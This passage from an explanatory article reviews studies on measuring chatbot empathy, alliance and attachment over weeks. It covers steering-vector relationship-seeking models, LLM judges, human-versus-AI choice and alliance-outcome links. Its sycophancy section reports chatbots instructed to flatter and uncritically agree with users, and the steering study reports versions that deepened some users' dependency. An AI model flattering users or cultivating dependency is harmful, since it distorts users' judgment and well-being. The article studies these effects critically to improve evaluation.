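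People who drop out of a study may still be using the chatbot. About 74 percent of the 1,205 users kept using Wysa after the first questionnaire, so most of those who skipped the second were probably still using it. Some may have been content with Wysa but tired of forms. Still, samples of long-term users are likely to contain too many satisfied people. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 survey, found that people who reported a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often. The survey can't show whether the alliance led to the use or the reverse, but either would produce this bias.

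### A month with the same chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by holding the chatbot's style constant for a month and losing few participants. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding version was formal and impersonal.

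Researchers usually produce such styles with written instructions, but a user can often get the model to drop them. Kirk and colleagues instead trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations while it processed a conversation. They made five versions by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, ranging from the most relationship-avoiding to the most relationship-seeking. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the multiplier, and the replies remained about equally coherent.

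The main trial ran in spring and early summer 2025. Of the 2,028 British adults who joined, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 1,820 of those reached the last day. Participants talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (personal well-being or British politics) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had just one conversation and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the AI.

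Participants rated the AI after each conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of relationship-seeking versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Down 0.17 per conversation for seeking versions, up 0.19 for avoiding ones |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not reliable) | No reliable overall change |
| Perceived understanding | 10.3 | Down 1.70 per week overall, faster for seeking versions |
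| Separation distress | 6.0 | Up 1.92 per week overall, faster for seeking versions |

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Fading novelty explains only part of this change, because ratings of the seeking versions fell by about 3 points (0.17 for each of the 19 later conversations). Ratings of the avoiding versions rose by nearly 4 points as people warmed to them. Early ratings can therefore be too low for avoiding chatbots as well as too high for seeking ones.

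Perceived understanding is the measure closest to perceived empathy. It combined three statements: that the user felt connected to the AI, that it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and that it really understood them. It fell by 1.70 percentage points a week, or about 5 points between the first Friday and the fourth. Scores for the seeking versions fell faster, but their lead only shrank from about 11.5 points in week 1 to about 9 in week 4, based on the published slopes.

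Dropout can't explain much of this decline, because nine in ten participants stayed and the dropout rate didn't differ between versions. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. The steering stayed the same, but the conversations may have become repetitive, or people may have come to expect more from something they talked to every day. Ratings of a fixed sample conversation would have helped distinguish between the two.

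The researchers measured separation distress, their main marker of attachment, with one statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Most of the increase occurred in the fourth and final week, when participants were about to lose access. "Finished this week" then meant the end of the conversations, rather than a break until Monday as it had in earlier weeks. Some of the increase may therefore reflect this change in meaning rather than attachment growing over the month.

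Other results suggest that attachment grew in some respects. After the month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future than those who had used avoiding versions. Among people who had only a single conversation, there was no reliable difference a month later. Reliance meant acting on the AI's advice or wanting to consult it between sessions. It was higher for people who discussed personal topics than for those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in week 1 to 10.1 points in week 4.

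If a company had asked for one satisfaction rating after the first conversation, it would have seen the 11-point lead and probably released a relationship-seeking version without knowing that most of the lead was temporary. It also couldn't have measured attachment, since few people can say after ten minutes whether they would miss a chatbot. Weekly satisfaction ratings wouldn't be enough either, because satisfaction can fall while attachment grows.

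But that combination was not typical. In Kirk and colleagues' analysis of individual trends, 45 percent of participants came to like the AI more and also felt sadder when the week's conversations ended. Another 23 percent liked it less but felt sadder, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI raised this second share by about 4 percentage points compared with relationship-avoiding ones. The main classification depends only on the direction of each trend, however small, so 23 percent is not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

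### What users bring from an earlier companion

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 experienced American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai about the companion they already had. Then 110 of these users began weekly conversations with Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was instructed to act as a companion and could draw on a participant's earlier sessions. Participants rated it on the same seven-point scales they had used for their own companion.

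| | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering | 303 | 110 | 95 | 91 | 84 |
| Human-likeness | 4.35 | 4.34 | 3.82 | 4.08 | 4.16 |
| Friend-like relationship | 4.71 | 4.28 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 4.18 |
| Connection | 5.30 | 5.18 | 4.92 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

People's views of their old companion strongly predicted how they rated Study Bot. For each extra point of human-likeness they had given the old companion, they gave Study Bot about 0.80 points more. For a friend-like relationship, the figure was 0.67. Neither association reliably weakened during the month. Given the spread of the ratings, these figures imply that opinions of the old companion account for roughly a third or more of the variation in Study Bot's first-week scores. Some of this may reflect a habit of rating everything high or low, which the study can't separate from a real transfer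 of feelings.

Carry-over matters little when the company randomly assigns testers to version A or B, but it is a serious problem if the company recruits testers for version B from a forum for Replika fans and compares them with ordinary users of version A.

The weekly pattern also shows why two measurements are too few. Someone who looked only at weeks 1 and 2 would conclude that Study Bot's appeal was fading, while someone who compared only weeks 1 and 4 would see hardly any change in connection and miss the dip in between.

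Dropout may also have contributed to the recovery after week 2, if a few very dissatisfied people left, but it probably doesn't explain the entire rise. The average rating for a friend-like relationship rose from 3.86 among 95 people to 4.18 among 84. If nobody's opinion had changed, the 11 who left would have had to average about 1.4, close to the lowest possible rating.

Hwang and colleagues describe the recovery as convergence, meaning that Study Bot came to seem more like the participants' own companions. By week 4, the difference was no longer statistically significant on several scales, though the sample had also shrunk. The gap for a friend-like relationship was still 0.64 points and clearly significant. The researchers also extended a U-shaped curve to predict when the remaining gaps would close. Such a curve keeps rising afterward, so it would soon predict that people prefer Study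 Bot to the companion they chose themselves.

### Fading, deepening or holding steady

Studies of older chatbots disagreed similarly. In *Can we be friends with Mitsuku?* (2021), Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot based on handwritten rules, and found that the social side of the relationship weakened as the novelty wore off. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human-chatbot relationships* (2022) and found that relationships formed gradually, helped by varied topics and personal disclosures. The studies differed in participants and methods as well as chatbots, so they don't show which system held people's interest better. Both predate the models most people use now.

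Alliance scores can also stay almost level. *Establishment and Maintenance of a Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (Snipes, Dorner‑Ciossek and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of an app for people with schizophrenia who have trouble with motivation, pleasure and social interest. The app provides daily lessons and activities rather than open-ended chat. Participants rated their alliance with it on the mARM, where 4 is neutral and 7 is the maximum. In one study the average was 5.15 after one week and 5.16 after three. In the other it was 5.36 in week 3 (45 people) and 5.48 in week 7 (44 people).

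Few people dropped out, so these averages largely avoid the problem in the Wysa data. But participants could receive up to $465 in one study and $735 in the other, and staff helped them install the app. Some who would otherwise have deleted it may have stayed for the money. The studies also had no comparison group, and the researchers worked for the two companies developing the app.

Individuals' scores can change even when the average stays level. Correlations between subscale scores in weeks 3 and 7 ranged from 0.27 to 0.84. At the lower end, scores in week 3 only weakly predicted scores in week 7, either because opinions changed or because the subscale was unreliable.

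The published figures are also inconsistent. Snipes and colleagues split the week 3 scores by symptom severity and report averages of 4.81 for 40 people and 4.99 for the other four. Those can't combine to give the overall average of 5.36, even with one more person included. If the lower figures are correct, the alliance grew by more than half a point instead of holding steady.

Different parts of a relationship may also develop at different rates. In a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Xu, Lee and colleagues reported a four-week study in which 56 people used the CBT chatbots Wysa and Youper. According to a review of the paper, CHI 2026 map's *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, the ratings formed two main factors, emotional support and help with goals. Control over the conversation also contributed.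 Trust and satisfaction seemed to accompany a supportive, effective relationship rather than drive it.

The questionnaire in that study is exploratory, and neither chatbot had a memory, so the two factors may not fit systems that keep track of a user's life for months. But Kirk and colleagues observed a similar distinction, with engagingness changing over repeated use while helpfulness stayed about the same. A single total score would have hidden this difference, as with the PETS subscales.

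### When to ask

Recent studies of mental health chatbots have begun to follow users for longer. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) examines how each user's alliance with a chatbot called Ash changes over four weeks. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of the chatbot Clare over four and eight weeks. For the company's comparison of versions A and B, a reasonable schedule would be:

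| Time | What to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first conversation | Expectations and ratings of any current AI companion | Earlier relationships color the first scores |
| After the first conversation | Perceived empathy, engagingness, helpfulness and the sample conversation | Nearly everyone is still there, so later dropouts have a score on record |
| End of week 1 | The same ratings, plus alliance and attachment | Users now have some shared history to judge |
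| End of week 2 | A short version | A temporary dip would otherwise go unseen |
| End of week 4 | Everything, including the sample conversation | Much of an early lead may have disappeared by now |
| End of week 8 | Everything again | Four weeks can't show whether a trend continues or levels off |

The company should send every questionnaire to everyone it assigned to a version, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Former users can't rate this week's conversations, but they can still say why they left. For each later date, the company should report how many people in each group answered and the scores that nonrespondents gave after their first conversation. If the people who left version B gave lower early scores than those who left version A, B's later average will look better than it should.

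Access should continue for some time after week 8, so that the prospect of losing the chatbot doesn't affect people's answers to the attachment items. If the company wants to know how people react to losing it, it can ask them separately a week after access ends.

Repeated questionnaires may also change users' answers by showing them what to watch for. To measure this, the company can randomly choose some users of each version to skip the questionnaires in weeks 1 and 2. If their week 4 scores match everyone else's, the earlier questionnaires probably had little effect on the ratings.

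## Comparing ratings with transcripts and with what users do

Most of the checks so far compare questionnaire answers with each other. The company also has transcripts of its conversations and a log of what users did afterward. If version B's users really feel better understood, an outside reader may be able to see why in the transcripts, and the users may behave differently.

### The cost of one poor reply

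For SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues had 109 employees of a large technology company use a chatbot for about four weeks, for anything from writing tasks to personal problems. This produced 695 conversations. Each person used one of four systems built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, all now long out of date. After each conversation, users rated every reply from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good") for empathy overall and on the seven dimensions. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply. Then they rated the conversation as a whole.

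Users thought empathy was relevant to only 46 percent of the replies. They gave at least one poor rating to about one in eight of the replies they rated on all seven dimensions. Conversations with at least one such reply scored 0.66 points lower for overall empathy, after controlling for the system, the topic and the user's characteristics. By comparison, a version of GPT-4 instructed to be empathic scored 0.35 to 0.47 points above the other three systems.

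A company that averages the ratings of individual replies would hardly notice such a failure, since nine 5s and a 1 average 4.6. But the poor reply may not have caused the whole drop. Someone who already disliked the chatbot would be more likely both to call a reply poor and to mark down the conversation. Users also gave their overall rating right after reviewing the replies one by one, which would have reminded them of the worst one. Asking half of the users for the overall rating first would show how much the reminder matters.

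Users' comments help explain why an outsider might rate the same conversation differently. One user who wanted to adopt leadership skills typed "simple steps to adopt" and got advice about adopting a child. The same user marked replies down for not including videos they had never asked for. A reader of the transcript could spot the misunderstanding once the user explained it, but could only guess that the user wanted videos.

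### What outside readers see

In experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, outside readers judged replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. When the human replies came from crisis-line volunteers, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. In another experiment, 58 people saw correctly labeled replies and also rated how understanding, validating and caring they were. GPT-4's replies scored higher on all three, most clearly on caring (3.24 against 2.69).

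This is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote replies that sound compassionate to a reader. It is weaker evidence about crisis responders, because only five took part and they had trained for phone calls, in which they can use their voice and ask what happened next. The researchers had also made up the accounts, so no recipients could confirm the readers' judgment. They caution that people who receive such replies might respond differently.

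Users and observers sometimes disagree. In the exercise-coaching study *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, some users rated the version without empathy as the most empathic. The researchers considered the difference between versions obvious, and a language model's ratings of 237 of the conversations supported their view. They concluded that non-expert users may struggle to tell levels of empathy apart.

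There are other possible explanations. Suppose Ruth gives a reply a 6 because the chatbot remembered the date of her exam, but two trained observers using ESHCC give it a low score because it doesn't mention her feelings. The observers are right about what the reply contains, but Ruth still felt understood because her idea of being understood is broader than their definition. In another case, a halo effect might have raised her rating, or the observers might have missed why a remark mattered to her. The company can find out which explanation applies by showing Ruth the reply and asking what she made of it.

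The company shouldn't average the two ratings, because Ruth's rating supports a claim about how users felt, while the observers' rating supports a claim about what the chatbot did.

### Can a language model do the judging?

Language models can read thousands of transcripts cheaply, so researchers increasingly use them as judges. They are better substitutes for trained observers than for users. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that models were generally reliable in the same contexts as experts, and much more reliable than crowdworkers. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviors. A model can therefore probably check whether a chatbot asked about the user's family, but it can't settle a question on which experts disagree.

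Predicting users' own ratings is harder. Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o 672 of the SENSE-7 conversations, along with definitions of the seven dimensions, and had it rate the chatbot's empathy. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' ratings. It matched the user's rating exactly 48.7 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because users rated 604 of the 672 conversations "good" or "very good". Always answering "very good" would match the user's rating exactly 46.7 percent of the time, and always answering "good" would come within one level 97 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did. The correlation is more informative, since a constant answer can't rank the conversations.

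Even a perfect reader of transcripts would make some errors in predicting users' ratings, because it's hard to tell from a conversation alone whether a user rates generously or strictly. Roughly a fifth of the variation in users' overall ratings came from differences among users that their measured characteristics didn't explain.

A model can also come close to users' average ratings without matching the ratings of individual users. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 96 conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 59 between two people. On a seven-point question about whether their partner had "genuine empathy", users gave the chatbots an average of 4.04 and the humans 5.42, although they rated the quality of the chatbot conversations higher. GPT-4o, which wasn't told which partners were chatbots, produced a similar gap in empathy (4.10 against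 4.98). But its ratings of the chatbots correlated at only 0.06 with the users' ratings. The two gaps may also have different causes, because users saw the word "Bot" before each of the chatbot's messages, while GPT-4o had only the text.

Other studies have found similarly weak links. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that people were more likely to pick a conversation as the more empathic one if a model had scored it higher. But each extra point multiplied the odds by only 1.15, which would raise an even chance to about 53 percent.

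*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) describes a chatbot called Carebot that human reviewers and model judges favored. The caregivers who used it didn't rate it higher overall, and more often found its replies too practical. The researchers point out that the judges saw single replies to single messages, whereas the caregivers had whole conversations about their own lives. Model judges may also favor text written in their own style. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that played no part in producing Carebot's training data, showed no preference for Carebot, but this result is hard to interpret because the order of the replies strongly influenced its choices.

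Before the company relies on a model judge, it should collect ratings from some users of both versions. It can then check whether the judge favors the same version as the users, and whether the judge's scores follow users' ratings within each version. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) uses part of this design, with ordinary readers, clinically trained raters and language models all judging the same 60 replies to people's posts. The company would also need ratings from the people who received the replies.

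### Two decks of cards

Even when people rate one source higher, they may not choose it. The first study by Wenger and colleagues had 152 participants, who each went through 20 rounds:

1. They read about a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house and learning that their father had died. They imagined being in it and wrote down three words for how they felt.
2. They chose between two decks of cards, one labeled "HUMAN" and the other "AI".
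3. They read a reply that the chosen source had written in advance for that situation. Research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o the AI ones.
4. They rated the reply on six statements much like those on Ruth's form.

The second study repeated this with students. The third used carefully selected human replies, some by crisis responders, from the research by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. They later received and rated up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen. The effect sizes in the table are shares of variation. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for empathy and the second for feeling heard.

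| Study | People | Chose the human | Effect size for choice | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) | Effect size for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 2. Imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.30 | 0.83 and 0.84 | 0.21 and 0.22 |
| 3. Selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.34 | 0.18 and 0.21 | 0.16 and 0.14 |
| 4. Own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.10 | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

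All of these differences are statistically significant, but the percentages and points are easier to interpret than the effect sizes. The effect size for choice is smallest in the fourth study, although the preference for humans was slightly stronger there than in the first two. A likely reason is that six choices measure someone's preference less precisely than 20 do. In the third study, the source accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in a person's ratings, even though the AI's average lead was small. The statistical model allowed the lead to vary from person to person, so the 15 percent probably reflects both people who clearly preferred the human replies and people who preferred the AI's.

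The preference for humans was also far from universal. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. In the second, 16 percent did, but about that many would do so by chance if every student had the same 58 percent probability of choosing the human in each round. The second study may therefore have had no distinct group of students who preferred the AI.

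### People rated only what they chose

On each choice in these studies, participants rated only the reply from the deck they had picked, AI or human. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of AI replies with the same person's ratings of human replies, so differences in how generously people rate can't explain the result. But a person may choose the AI in some situations and a human in others.

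Suppose someone rates every reply 6 after a small upset and 4 after a serious one, whether an AI or a human wrote it. She has ten upsets of each kind. She takes seven small ones and two serious ones to the AI, and the other 11 to a human. The AI replies then average 5.6 and the human replies 4.5, even though the source has no effect on how she rates a reply.

Self-selection probably doesn't explain the AI's whole lead, because readers in the studies by Ovsyannikova and colleagues didn't choose the source and still rated AI replies higher. But in *AI can help people feel heard*, where people didn't choose either, human and AI replies scored about the same when accurately labeled. The true size of the lead is therefore uncertain.

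Researchers could remove the problem by telling people in advance that they will get the source they ask for only half the time, at random, and then asking which source they want. They could then compare AI and human replies among people who wanted the same source.

### Is choice or rating the better criterion?

Choices have consequences, so people are less likely to inflate them out of politeness than they are ratings. In the first two studies, people had up to 20 opportunities to discover that they liked the AI's replies better, yet on average they chose humans more often. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because someone may value a clumsy message that another person took the time to write. Similarly, many participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait for a human reply.

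The main scores may also have missed much of what people based their choices on. The AI's replies had no reliable advantage over high-quality human replies in how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the responder. If people wanted connection, their choices and ratings are easier to reconcile, because feeling connected was only one of the six statements in the first study's score and wasn't part of the main scores in the other three. Wenger and colleagues also note that they asked mostly for positive judgments and might have found mixed feelings if they had asked whether a reply was disturbing.

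However, people choose before they have read anything. The word "HUMAN" might make them think of a kind friend, but the replies came from research assistants or paid strangers. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that people who dislike AI in general might also avoid it whatever the task. Participants could choose freely over many rounds, so some may have tried both decks out of curiosity, which would push the percentages toward 50.

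Ratings are more direct evidence than choices that users felt understood. To show that people would turn to a chatbot for support when they could have a person instead, choices are better evidence. The company's comparison is simpler because versions A and B are both AI. The company can let people try both under neutral names, in random order, and then ask which one they want for their next conversation. If they rate B higher but choose A, the company should find out what its questionnaire doesn't measure before it releases B.

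### When agreement passes for empathy

Suppose Ruth writes that she failed because the examiner was unfair. Version A asks how much she practiced, while version B says she has every right to be angry. She may feel better understood by B just because it took her side. Such excessive agreement and flattery is called sycophancy, and it could raise a chatbot's empathy scores even if the chatbot understands people no better.

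*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for conversations with no clearly correct answer. Its eight items form three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). In two studies with 586 people in total, each participant read a conversation between somebody else and a chatbot instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The table shows how the ratings correlated with perceived empathy and trust in the two studies.

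| Scale | Perceived empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34 and 0.34 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09 and −0.06 | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.24 and 0.25 |
| Total | 0.32 and 0.24 | −0.08 and −0.11 |

People seem to mistake agreement for empathy to some extent, but a correlation of 0.34 means that the two ratings share only about 12 percent of their variation, so most of what people call empathy must be something else. Flattery was barely related to perceived empathy and went with lower trust, at least among readers, who may notice flattery more easily than the person receiving it. The total score hides these differences. Its correlation with trust is close to zero because excitement and obsequiousness correlate with trust in opposite directions.

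The correlations don't show that agreement caused the higher empathy ratings. A chatbot instructed to challenge people may also sound colder. To separate the effects of agreement and warmth, the company could write replies that disagree warmly, such as "Failing twice must hurt. Could skipping the practice papers have mattered more than the examiner?" If people rate these replies as low in empathy, agreement may be raising scores on the scale. If the replies score about as well as equally warm ones that agree, agreement is unlikely to explain version B's lead.

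*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning users about sycophancy helps them see through it. In the study, 2,610 people used GPT-4o to discuss a real conflict. In every group, the researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The chat window had no label, a label saying that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree even when the user was wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

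The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. They also made people see the chatbot as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it, but people felt just as understood, validated and cared for as they did without a warning. The warnings had no reliable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or intended to repair the relationship.

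The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that they would conclude a warning didn't help only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two warnings allowed improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings might therefore have reduced this belief about as much as they reduced trust. The study also measured people's intention to repair the relationship without checking whether they apologized.

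The result for feeling understood matters more for validating empathy scales. People warned that the chatbot might agree with anything still gave it about the same ratings, so the company can't assume that warning users about sycophancy will remove its effect on their empathy scores. The company has to measure sycophancy separately, preferably from transcripts.

Language models may not be good judges of these transcripts. Rehani and colleagues had three models rate all 838 conversations and had people rate a sample of them. All three models easily separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, but they exaggerated the difference in excitement. The gap was about 0.4 points on a five-point scale in the human readers' ratings and 1.85 to 2.21 in the models'. For uncritical agreement, the human gaps were 1.76 and 1.19, and the models' gaps were 2.24 to 2.55. An overall impression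 seems to have influenced the models' ratings on every item, like the halo effect in people. The paper names different models in different places, so it's unclear which ones produced these ratings.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more encouraging. It used a language model to rate flattery and agreement in 10,022 conversations and checked a sample against human raters. The model's ratings matched the human ratings at least as well as the human ratings matched one another. By contrast, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.14 between human and model ratings of deference in individual responses, compared with 0.60 for guardedness. Deference isn't quite the same as sycophancy, but the results probably differ partly because the two sycophancy studies included chatbots that researchers had deliberately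 made more agreeable. Versions A and B probably differ much less, so the company should test a model judge on its own transcripts.

### What people disclose

People can disclose more to a chatbot without rating it as more trustworthy, although researchers often treat disclosure as a sign of trust. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people talked with two identical scripted chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. They didn't rate either as significantly more trustworthy, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

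A study with 22 people would usually miss a difference in trust smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so participants may have trusted Sam somewhat more. They might also have written more to Sam because they thought they were supposed to. Still, a researcher who measured only trust would have missed the change in behavior, and one who counted only words might have assumed that trust had risen.

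Word counts are a crude measure of disclosure. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people leave out details when they trust a partner's intelligence. Ruth may write "Failed again" to someone who will understand and three paragraphs to someone who won't. In SENSE-7, users wrote longer messages in conversations with a poor reply (190 characters on average, against 141), and those conversations lasted longer (11.7 turns against 9.5). Some users were probably explaining themselves again. Observers should therefore count words and also rate how personal each message is.

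### Use is not benefit

Each behavior supports a narrower conclusion than a company might like.

| Behavior | What it can show | How it can mislead | A better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which source people expect to prefer | General dislike of AI or curiosity may decide it | Let people try both versions under neutral names first |
| Return | That people still want or need the chatbot | Distress, habit or growing attachment can also bring them back | Ask why they returned and what else they could have done |
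| Disclosure | What people are willing to tell it | People may write more because it misunderstood them | Have observers rate how personal the content is |
| Following advice | How much the chatbot influences people | Following bad advice counts as success | Check what people did and judge the advice separately |
| Waiting or paying | How much people value a source compared with their time or money | Imagined waits cost nothing, and payment depends on income | Use real waits or small real payments |

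Whether users come back is the most tempting measure because companies already record it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed 349 Belgians who had used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support, and included a Dutch translation of the DWAI. Among 73 students, those with higher alliance scores tended to use chatbots more often (rank correlation 0.36) and have longer conversations (0.33). Among 266 members of the public, the correlation was 0.26 for frequency and near zero (0.03) for length.

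The link with frequency of use is some evidence that alliance scores relate to behavior, although people reported their own use and more than two-thirds of the students said they rarely used chatbots this way. It isn't evidence that the chatbots helped, because people who feel worse may need more support and come back more often. About four in five members of the public found the conversations helpful, but the researchers warn that this doesn't make them effective, and they didn't measure whether anyone's mental health improved. The company's log would look the same whether Ruth opened the chatbot every night because it helps her prepare for the exam or because talking to it is easier than telling her family.

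## Testing whether scores predict health and well-being

To claim that version B is good for people, the company has to measure users' health or well-being later and check whether those who gave higher scores did better. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this for decades using ratings of the alliance between client and therapist, so their results are the natural benchmark.

### What the alliance predicts in human therapy

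*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 samples totaling about 30,000 patients. In face-to-face therapy, patients with a stronger alliance tended to have better outcomes (correlation 0.278, 95 percent interval 0.256 to 0.299). The correlation was almost the same in another 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or phone (0.275, interval 0.205 to 0.344). This second figure is a poor benchmark for chatbots, because therapy by email, video or phone is normally given by a person.

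A correlation of 0.278 means alliance and outcome share about 8 percent of their variation. If both follow a normal distribution, about 59 percent of patients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 percent of other patients. The correlation is therefore useful for describing a large group but of little use for predicting one patient's outcome.

The correlation was 0.25 when patients rated their own outcome, 0.22 when independent observers rated it, and 0.23 for other sources, such as records of sobriety or return to hospital. The similar figures suggest that patients filling in both questionnaires in the same mood doesn't fully explain the link.

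It is harder to show that the alliance causes the improvement. Alliance ratings from the last few sessions correlated more strongly with outcome (0.30) than ratings from the first five (0.22). This may be partly because the later ratings are made closer to when outcome is measured. But patients also know by then whether therapy is working, and may think better of a therapist who has already helped them. To test this idea, Flückiger and colleagues looked at 66 studies that reported the correlation with and without adjustment for characteristics such as initial symptoms and early improvement. The correlation averaged 0.25 without adjustment and 0.22 with it, so the factors those studies measured explain only a small part of the relationship. Randomly assigning patients to a good or a bad alliance would settle the question, but the researchers consider this ethically and conceptually impossible.

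### Improvement also strengthens the alliance

Researchers can learn more about the direction of the effect by measuring alliance and symptoms at every session. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this for the first seven sessions, using data on 5,350 patients from 17 studies. They compared each patient with that patient's own average, so differences between patients, such as cheerfulness or a tendency to give everything high ratings, can't by themselves create a correlation.

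| Measured first | Measured next | Usual gap | Change in the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance after a session | Symptoms before the next session | A week | −0.065 |
| Symptoms before a session | Alliance after that session | About 50 minutes | −0.148 |

The last column gives the change in the second measure, in standard deviations, when the first is one standard deviation above the patient's usual level, after adjusting for the second measure's previous value. Both effects are statistically reliable. When patients felt a stronger alliance than usual, they had slightly fewer symptoms a week later, and when they arrived with fewer symptoms than usual, they rated the alliance higher afterward. The second effect is larger, but it had much less time to fade, so we can't tell from these figures which direction matters more.

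Even this comparison doesn't rule out other causes. A promotion at work could make a patient warmer toward the therapist one week and less depressed the next. But the result is a good reason to expect that a correlation between chatbot ratings and later health partly reflects reverse causation, in which feeling better raises the score.

### CanRelax, an app for people with cancer

*Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few tests with a chatbot. The researchers studied their app, CanRelax 2.0, which offers relaxation and mindfulness exercises and weekly coaching by Lumy, a chatbot that follows prewritten rules. A randomized trial had already shown that the app reduced distress in adults with cancer. For the alliance analysis, the researchers pooled all the app's users, including people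 from the waiting list and a nonrandomized group with low initial distress, so the analysis is observational even though the data come from a trial.

The 117 participants rated their alliance in week 4 on an adapted version of the WAI-I, with Lumy's name in the bond items and the app's name in the task and goal items. They reported their distress at the start and in week 10, on a scale from 0 to 45. Average distress fell from 16.2 to 11.9. The correlations below are adjusted for initial distress, age, sex and how much participants had expected the app to help.

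| Part of the alliance | Average score (1 to 5) | Correlation with distress in week 10 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.43 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |
| Task | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Goal | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |

A negative correlation means people with a stronger alliance had less distress. The total is close in size to the adjusted figure of 0.22 from human therapy, but its interval runs from no relationship to one stronger than therapists typically achieve. Schläpfer and colleagues attribute about 5 percent of the change in distress to the alliance, but squaring −0.18 gives about 3 percent of the variation remaining after the adjustments.

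The sample is also selective, because 160 of the 277 people lacked the follow-up answers needed for the analysis. Those 160 resembled the others at the start, but some may have left because the app wasn't helping. The researchers think losing these people makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

People who expected more from the app before using it later reported a stronger alliance, so an alliance score partly reflects users' prior expectations. Those expectations don't explain the link between alliance and distress, though. The correlation was −0.15 after adjusting for initial distress alone, and it became slightly stronger after also adjusting for expectations, age and sex.

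### Why did the bond predict so little?

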